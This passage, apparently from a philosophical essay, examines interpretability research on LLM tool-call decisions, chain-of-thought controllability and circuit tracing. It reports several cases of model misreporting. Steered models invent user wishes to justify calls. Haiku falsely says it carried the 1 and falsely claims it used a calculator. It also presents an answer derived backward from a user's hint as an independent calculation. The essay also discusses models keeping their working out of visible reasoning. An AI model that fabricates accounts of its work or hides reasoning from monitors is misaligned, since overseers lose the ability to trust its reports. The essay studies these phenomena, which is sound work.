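Sun and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't. The tasks ranged from adding 20 + 20 and naming the capital of France to arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented people, which no model could answer from memory. Models called tools far too often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

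The researchers then made each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these labels better than the models' own written judgments did, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need tools but don't act on that knowledge. "Know" seems too strong, because the probe found information that predicts failure, which might be as simple as the length of the numbers in the question. By Stich's standard, this information looks more like a subdoxastic state than a belief, because it has too little influence on what the model does.

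The information became useful once it was in the text. Software used the probe's reading to choose the opening sentence of the model's response, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that the model needed a tool, and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by just 1.7 percentage points, although the sentence was only partly effective on the Llama models.

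Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for a model's decision to call a tool, which is different from its need for one. They studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using requests from When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed one of the available tools, while others came with tools that couldn't help.

They let the models reason and act as usual, then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each run would end in a tool call. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The prediction at that point matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

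The probes did noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The researchers suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. The information may also have still been there at earlier positions, where attention could reach it, while the activation the probe was reading mostly concerned the next word. Boppana and colleagues had to combine activations from many positions for much the same reason.

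An early lean towards an answer doesn't necessarily determine it, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried steering. They averaged the activations from just before runs that ended in a tool call, did the same for runs that didn't, and took the difference, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". They added this difference to induce calls and subtracted it to prevent them. They tested each direction on 100 new requests, using only cases where the model had originally done the opposite. According to their abstract, steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. The table shows the rates at the greatest steering strength, with reasoning switched on.

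| Model and requests | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the researchers' direction is specifically related to calling tools. But they applied it both before the models began writing and while the models wrote. Like Cox and colleagues' steering, the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the state before the first word normally determines the decision.

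One result counts against the idea that the model decides first and its written reasoning has no effect on the decision. The strongest steering induced tool calls from Qwen3-4B on 62% of the When2Call requests when the model could reason, but on only 29% with reasoning switched off. If the reasoning had no effect, allowing it shouldn't make the decision so much easier to flip. The difference may be partly because a longer text gave the steering more tokens to act on, but some of the steering's effect seems to have reached the decision through the written steps.

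### Reasons for a choice that someone else made

A user told Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model wrote that it had no way to play music and offered to adjust the volume. Under steering it wrote about the same problem, raised the possibility that the user wanted the volume changed, and called the tool with the volume at 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the steered and unsteered responses and sort the changes into six categories. The two models chose the same category for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered response supported the call with an invented fact, value or user wish. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

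This is probably rationalisation in part, but the researchers chose requests on which the model had originally made no call, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing. Almost any text that leads from such a request to a call has to make something up. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction.

Preventing calls had a different effect. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one. The steered model deliberated over whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more details. When steering prevented Qwen3-4B's calls on When2Call, the judges most often described its deliberation as longer and more hesitant, and they seldom found invented facts.

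The text in these cases may give some of the model's reasons without fully explaining its decision. A reader of the Pleasanton run would learn which consideration the model wrote down before it gave up the search, and that consideration may well have contributed, but she wouldn't learn why such a small worry prevailed. It prevailed because the researchers subtracted a vector, which was a cause of the decision but not anyone's reason for it.

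### Choosing the tool and filling in the details

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the next stage, in which the model picks one of several tools. They steered in the same way, averaging activations over two or three requests for each tool. For example, adding the "search" average minus the "weather" average to the activation for a weather question should make the model choose search instead. The models wrote no reasoning first, because the prompt already contained the beginning of a call and the tool's name came next.

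The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs of an original tool and a intended replacement. In the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, steering produced the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 77–100% across all 12 models. The difference is probably mostly due to scoring, because the revised version counts a switch only if the model writes the tool's full name. The eight larger models still score 81–100% when only the first token is counted.

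Steering never switched between send_email and send_message, whose averages were nearly the same. With real tools from the ToolBench collection, it usually reached the right subject area, such as finance, but it reached the exact tool in only 23–37% of pairs for the eight larger models. The direction seems to represent the kind of help requested more than the specific tool that provides it.

Wu and colleagues applied most of this steering at the last layer, where it can change only the scores for the next token, not any earlier computation about which tool to call. To test whether the network represents the choice in earlier layers, they compared their direction with one that only raised the score of the target tool's name. Their direction switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely.

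They also removed the part of their direction that pointed towards the tools' names. At the middle layers where the direction had the greatest advantage, 92–100% of the switches still occurred, but at the last layer almost none did. This is good evidence that the network represents something about which tool to use before it picks a word.

A model mostly fits a tool call's arguments to the tool name already written, whether or not that tool suits the request. When steering turned a weather call into a search, one model changed the argument from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo", as a search engine requires. When steering turned a request to translate "hello" into a call to a music player, the model gave "hello" as the song. Wu and colleagues got similar results by writing the new tool's name into the text instead of steering. They also tried to steer an argument's value directly, but failed.

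### Whether the calculator's work is part of the reasoning

If a person divided 68,000,000 by 550,000 in her head, we would call the division part of her reasoning. It is less clear whether the division is part of an agent's reasoning when a calculator does it.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for including such outside help in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They rely on a principle of parity: if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we shouldn't refuse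 to call it cognitive just because it happens outside.

In "The Extended Mind", a tool must be more than useful to count as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook is always there, he can consult it easily, he trusts what it says without checking, and he put the information there because he had once accepted it. A calculator can meet the first three conditions for an agent that calls it routinely, but not the last, because it returns numbers the agent has never seen. A web search fits the conditions less well, because its results are other people's claims, which the agent should assess before using.

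Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They joke that a pencil would have to think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that no single neuron thinks so either. This seems right, and it is close to what Bennett and Hacker say about brains, which is that a part can contribute to someone's thinking without itself thinking. But the reply only shows that the pencil could be part of a thinker, and gives no reason to believe it is.

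Rupert, who would also give up the personal level, has a more empirical objection. Human memory has peculiarities, such as the way learning a new association can make an old one harder to recall. Entries in a notebook don't interfere with each other this way. If memory and notebooks follow different laws, he argues, grouping them together adds little to a science of the mind, and we can simply say that people use notebooks skilfully.

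Clark and Chalmers attribute the belief to Otto as a person, and they treat his notebook as part of what makes it true that he believes it. Even if they are right, the notebook's role is like that of a brain area. The same principle applies to the agent and its calculator. Suppose a newer model does the division in its layers instead of using the calculator. If we regard that arithmetic as mechanism, parity gives us no reason to count the calculator's arithmetic as reasoning, because moving a process outside the model doesn't make it any more like something the whole agent does.

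So the calculator's work can help explain how the agent got 124 without being a step in the agent's reasoning. The test of answerability separates the agent's reasoning from the calculator's work fairly well. We can sensibly ask why the agent divided the population by the area and not the other way round, and a good answer would mention what density is. If we ask why 68,000,000 divided by 550,000 is 123.636, the answer is about arithmetic or the calculator's circuits, and neither is a reason the agent had.

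The chain of thought resembles Otto's notebook more than any tool does. The model wrote it, uses it to generate each new token and normally relies on it. The comparison is still imperfect, because Otto has other ways to learn about the world, while a standard network has only its parameters and the text.

### Following instructions about the reasoning

Tool calls seem deliberate partly because a user can ask for one and get it. Frankish thinks slow reasoning is something people do on purpose. If a model also writes its chain of thought on purpose, we might expect it to be able to write it differently on request.

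Early results suggested that models mostly can't control their written reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as its language, format and length. Each open model it covered, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, complied in less than 25% of its chains of thought, and compliance fell as problems got harder.

In March 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers released a larger test called CoT-Control. It combines over 13,000 problems with instructions such as avoiding a relevant keyword, writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports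 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top scores most likely differ because OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a year old, as a current frontier model.

The same models followed such instructions 37.8–69.3% of the time when the instructions applied to the final answer. They often understood what they had to do in the reasoning and saw that they were failing. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times. By the tests for the personal level, this is something like awareness without control.

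People do badly at some of these tasks as well. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They rang it more than once a minute on average. The students could still think about things on purpose, so a model's failure to keep a word out of its reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning isn't voluntary. Failure to write the reasoning in lowercase is stronger evidence, since a person working on paper could easily do that.

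In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) traced much of the difficulty to the first word. Qwen3-32B gave the token "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of its reasoning. Adding an instruction about the reasoning to the prompt lowered this only to 99.40%. The instruction made suitable openings more likely, but their combined probability still averaged less than 0.25%.

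When the researchers prevented the model from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", its average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 0.490. Even a single suitable token at the beginning could help a lot. So these models can often keep to an unusual style once they have started, but a very strong habit stops them from starting.

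This explanation works best for instructions to add something or change the style. When the researchers supplied a suitable opening, models improved much less at avoiding a word than at following those instructions. Models that were better at adding and restyling also tended to be slightly worse at avoiding things. Twelve models and two avoidance tasks are limited evidence, but a single score for control probably combines at least two abilities.

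### A model that can do it

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), control is no longer rare. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens on question-answering problems from CoT-Control. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In its own test, the UK's AI Security Institute found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and it also found much less control over longer stretches of reasoning.

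One instruction was to alternate between capital and lowercase letters, without mentioning the rule, while solving a problem about particles that decay on their way to a detector. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to comply, but did not comply. Astra began "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY" and kept alternating through the whole derivation, which reached the right answer.

Neither the earlier low scores nor Astra's score settles whether a chain of thought is an intentional action or is involuntary, like a heartbeat. Most of the instructions concern the form of the text, whereas the control that matters on Frankish's view is over the course of the thinking, such as deciding to check a step or try another method. A person can have plenty of that control without being able to think in alternating capitals. Developers also train models mainly to reach right answers, which does little to teach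 them to reason in odd styles on request.

Astra's result is still some evidence of deliberate control. Its control improved on all eight types of instruction in OpenAI's test, including some that people would find very awkward, and this flexibility is a large part of what we mean by being able to do something at will. The result doesn't settle whether the will is the model's, because the user chose the style and the test only measures whether the text changes to match.

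OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased. Astra gained it during reinforcement learning, whereas a smaller model in the earlier CoT-Control work lost more than 90% of its score during the same kind of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It found that control increased along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

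That connection suggests that a model may be better able to control its written reasoning when it relies on that reasoning less. In another of OpenAI's examples, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol named William Clark, Reagan's interior secretary, in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then gave the right answer.

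In the particle problem, Astra controlled the style of text that contained its working. Here it controlled the text completely, but the text had nothing to do with the question. The network must have retrieved Clark's name in its layers, either while it was writing about the mug or just afterwards, and the example doesn't show that the model had any control over this retrieval.

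## Computation inside a single forward pass

Probes and steering could test whether William Clark's name was present in GPT-6 Astra's activations while the model wrote about the mug, and whether the name affected the answer, but researchers would have to decide in advance to look for it. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to follow the steps from a prompt to the next token without requiring researchers to choose beforehand which concepts to look for.

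### How circuit tracing works

Most neurons, the individual units in a network's feed-forward layers, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The likely reason for this mixing is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second set of units, called features, to do the same job as the neurons but be easier to interpret. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

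Each feature reads the activation x at its own layer and takes on a strength

a = f(w · x)

where w is a list of numbers learned in training and f turns anything below a threshold into zero. Active features then add to the output of that layer's feed-forward part and of later ones. Training pushes the features to match the original outputs while keeping nearly all of them at zero. In Haiku, about 235 are active per token on average. A person can look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

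For one prompt and one next token, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3, and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them has a weight of 1.2. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines whether it is active. To make this sum exact, the researchers hold fixed the attention patterns, which set how much information each position takes from each earlier one. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.

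The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats this sort of condensing as necessary to understand the graph.

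The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such tests for a range of Haiku's abilities.

### Adding 36 and 59

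When Haiku completes "36+59=", its graph has separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the paths favor 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs something like it. Before the threshold, a feature can only add up what it gets from each input. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5. Its totals would have to satisfy

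total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both pairs on the left put the feature over its threshold, at least one pair on the right must do so too, though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. So the network has to recognise particular combinations first and put them together afterwards.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they advise against reading much into the exact digits. More importantly, the size path stayed mostly intact when they suppressed a last digit. In the method children learn at school, by contrast, you can't work out the tens digit until you know the carry from the ones.

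Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its parameters. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the account an onlooker would have given. The account was partly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9 separately from the tens.

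The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

"Reasoning" seems the wrong word for what this circuit does, since it estimates the sum's approximate size and looks up its last digit. The ability to add belongs to the whole model, which has it because of the circuit. Haiku did add 36 and 59, just as a woman who sees at a glance that the answer is 95 has added them, but both would be wrong to say that they carried the 1.

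### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science would call the account of Haiku's addition a mechanistic explanation, or at least a sketch of one. According to Millière and Buckner, such an explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do to one another, and how their organisation produces what we want to explain. Here the parts are features, which promote and suppress other features and are organised into parallel paths that meet at the answer.

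The evidence for a mechanism comes from interventions. Millière and Buckner adopt an account on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y, or its probability, with everything else held fixed. They contrast mechanistic explanation with what they call the Re-description Fallacy. Haiku predicts the next token by multiplying matrices whether it gets a sum right or wrong, so this description can't explain how it gets one right.

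*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) divides the search for a mechanism into decomposition (breaking the system into parts and jobs), localisation (finding which part does which job) and an optional recomposition (building a working model from the findings). Mechanisms nest inside one another, and an explanation usually stops at parts that researchers in the field find unproblematic. Circuit tracing stops at features, which is a weak point because researchers train features rather than find them in the network.

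A mechanistic explanation has to describe the parts differently from the ability it explains. Saying that Haiku adds because it has adding features would repeat the homunculus error of explaining an ability by attributing it to a part. The same applies to "reasoning" and "planning". They may name something the whole model does, or they may describe how its parts work together, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

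### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a two-step path, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin that bypass the "Texas" features.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swaps required a stronger intervention when the replacement wasn't a US state, which suggests that the circuit is partly specific to states.

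The word "reasoning" comes closer to describing the circuit itself here than in any other traced case. Rupert discusses what it would mean to find neural patterns that match the steps of a valid argument, and this circuit is a small example in a machine. The content of the middle step depends on the first premise, and changing that content changes the conclusion to the one that would follow from it. If Haiku explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, it would be giving a good justification. Unlike its story about carrying the 1, that explanation would also be a largely correct account of what caused the answer.

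Still, each feature in the path just makes other features more or less active. The pattern looks like an inference only when we consider the path as a whole. The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku could do anything else with its Texas step, such as detect a mistake in it. A person asked the same question might also say "Austin" without consciously thinking of Texas, and we would probably say she knew the answer rather than that she reasoned her way to it.

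### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

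Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced a line about a verdant meadow. That line makes sense but doesn't rhyme with the first, so the injected word overrode the rhyme constraint. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the features may not cover every word.

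A word that researchers can decode early isn't necessarily a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places in the network from which a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activation changes the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ask for more. On their definition, a model plans only if it has a representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

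1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" whether or not it had represented Austin, so the second condition is not met.

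Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so most of the influence passes through intermediate steps.

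The result was different on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when the researchers steered it towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the steered model finish each. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the steered line had done little to prepare for it. These models seem to begin the line without a planned rhyme. Near the end, features that activate when a line is about to finish direct attention back to the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward.

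*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break inside a couplet, where planning would be useful, but not at the line break after it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't specific to the line break inside the couplet.

Two models can both write a rhyming couplet even if only one of them chose the rhyme in advance. Saying that a model plans is therefore a claim about its internal organisation, and interventions can show that claim to be false. But the word "planning" also mixes the language of reasoning with the language of mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku considers several endings and reasons backwards from one, as we would say of a poet, but their evidence is that some features promote others. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word, in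 whatever context it appears. As with addition, no single part of the network does the planning.

The statement "the rabbit features are Haiku's plan" is partly personal-level and partly subpersonal by Dänzer's definition. Such statements can be true, but they need an argument that the arrangement of parts is enough for the whole to have a plan. The rewritten lines provide part of that argument. However, a person's plans normally connect with much else that she wants and believes, and the rewritten lines don't show that the choice of "rabbit" connects with anything beyond one line of verse.

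### Three traced chains of thought

Hint tests don't show how a model arrives at its written steps. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to examine how Haiku produced a particular number in its working, and compared three cases.

In the first case, Haiku had to calculate the square root of 0.64. It wrote the right value, and the graph showed that it calculated it from the square root of 64, so the working was genuine.

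In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They add that their method may have missed something, such as a guess based on the most common cosine values.

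The third case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The problem's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed Haiku dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its answer for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's working changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, Haiku gave the correct value whatever the user suggested.

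The third case looks like unwritten reasoning from a hint. Dividing 4 by 5 is a sound way to find what the cosine would have to be if the user were right, but the text presents the result as an independent calculation. So "reasoning" describes the hidden step at least as well as the written one. Lindsey and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", but the graph shows no motive. It doesn't even show why Haiku used the user's answer, since that depends on attention.

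They chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the comparison of circuits with written steps in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Tracing every token of a long chain of thought takes too much computation, so their method picks a few tokens from each sentence. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and what followed. It traces a small circuit for each sentence, compresses the circuits into vectors, and links the vectors into a graph of the whole chain. It builds a second graph from the sentences as written, and treats a large distance between the two graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness.

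On four sets of labelled examples, this detected unfaithful chains better than the methods Shen and colleagues compared it with. The result is useful, but the method compares two summaries of what goes on inside the network. It builds the graph of the written steps from the model's own activations, averaged over each sentence at one layer, rather than from what the sentences mean to a reader. The labels are also based on signs of unfaithfulness that people can observe, because nobody had an independent record of how the model reached its answers. A high score therefore shows that circuits help predict those labels, but not whether a flagged chain misreports the computation as Haiku's did in the cosine example.

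### How far to trust a circuit

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. Even in these cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The Dallas and "rabbit" circuits show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

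The replacement also differs from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran features in place of the feed-forward parts of a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. For Haiku, the features' average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Each graph includes error nodes to account for the difference, but nobody can interpret them. On a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

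Holding attention fixed hides other steps. Haiku chose B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows little more than that Haiku read the letter B from the right place, but not how it recognised that this was the right place.

Interventions reveal some of these errors, but not all. One layer after a change, the responses of the replacement and the original are fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grow from layer to layer. The number of steps in a graph is also a poor guide to the number in the model, because a feature can write to many later layers at once, which can make a long chain of steps look short. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, features that write to a single layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" steps, which the cross-layer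 features collapsed into the first layer.

Even if the replacement were perfect, the usual standards might not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tried every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as a set of logic gates, which makes over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

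Those circuits were tested only on their output, but stricter tests didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Bigger networks had more possible explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Language models learn very many tasks, which may help, but the researchers reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show it.

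Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a related problem in models that reason by feeding activations back into the network instead of writing out words. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through several paths at once from one such model, Coconut. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that went through the same stages of training but had no feedback. Removing Coconut's hidden "thoughts" cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. On the path-finding problems, accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, so a pattern can look like reasoning on a task where the model doesn't need those thoughts.

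Several circuits can fit one behaviour in two ways. The network may really contain more than one route to an answer, as Haiku has both the path through Texas and the shortcut. Or several descriptions of the same network may pass every test, so that we can't tell which is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that the second situation need not matter if we only want to predict and control what the network does. For example, swapping Texas for California produces Sacramento whichever detailed account is right.

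When two explanations fit a network equally well, the ambiguity matters more if we want to say that a circuit reasons. A network might compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". These are different arguments for the same conclusion. If both fit the network equally well, we can say what it is able to work out, but not which steps it took.

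## Internal content the model can put into words

Circuit tracing follows how features in a network affect one another, but it doesn't separate what a model could report from what it couldn't, which is the distinction that matters for the awareness test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that a small part of the activations in Claude models is available for report and flexible use, while most of it isn't. This is the best evidence against drawing the line between reasoning and mechanism at the edge of the text, which would be reasonable if a model could report nothing in its layers.

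### The Jacobian lens

The team looked for directions in the activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either next or later on. Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t. If you change one of its numbers slightly, the numbers in the final layer change slightly too, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The researchers computed its average:

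J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average is over positions t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This gives one table for each layer.

The model already has a table of its own, W, that turns the final activation into a score for every token. Multiplying W by J(ℓ) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider" is a direction v(spider), and an activation that points strongly along it tends, on average, to make the model say "spider" at some point. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

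lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm rescales the vector, and list the words with the highest scores.

In any one prompt, a direction may make "spider" more likely for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many passages leaves the directions that make the word available in general. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

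The vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so these directions can be combined in countless ways to build the same activation. Only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything you can make by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they only give the next word.

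### Report and control

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before Sonnet answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". So the answer depends on the J-space, which isn't very surprising because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's output. The discovery is that the same directions also have other functions.

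In another experiment, Sonnet had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout from a range of layers was "orange". When Sonnet was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting. It was unclear from GPT-6 Astra's text about a ceramic mug whether a model has any control over what its layers retrieve. Sonnet's layers did this calculation because of the instruction in the prompt, so the model has at least some control when instructed.

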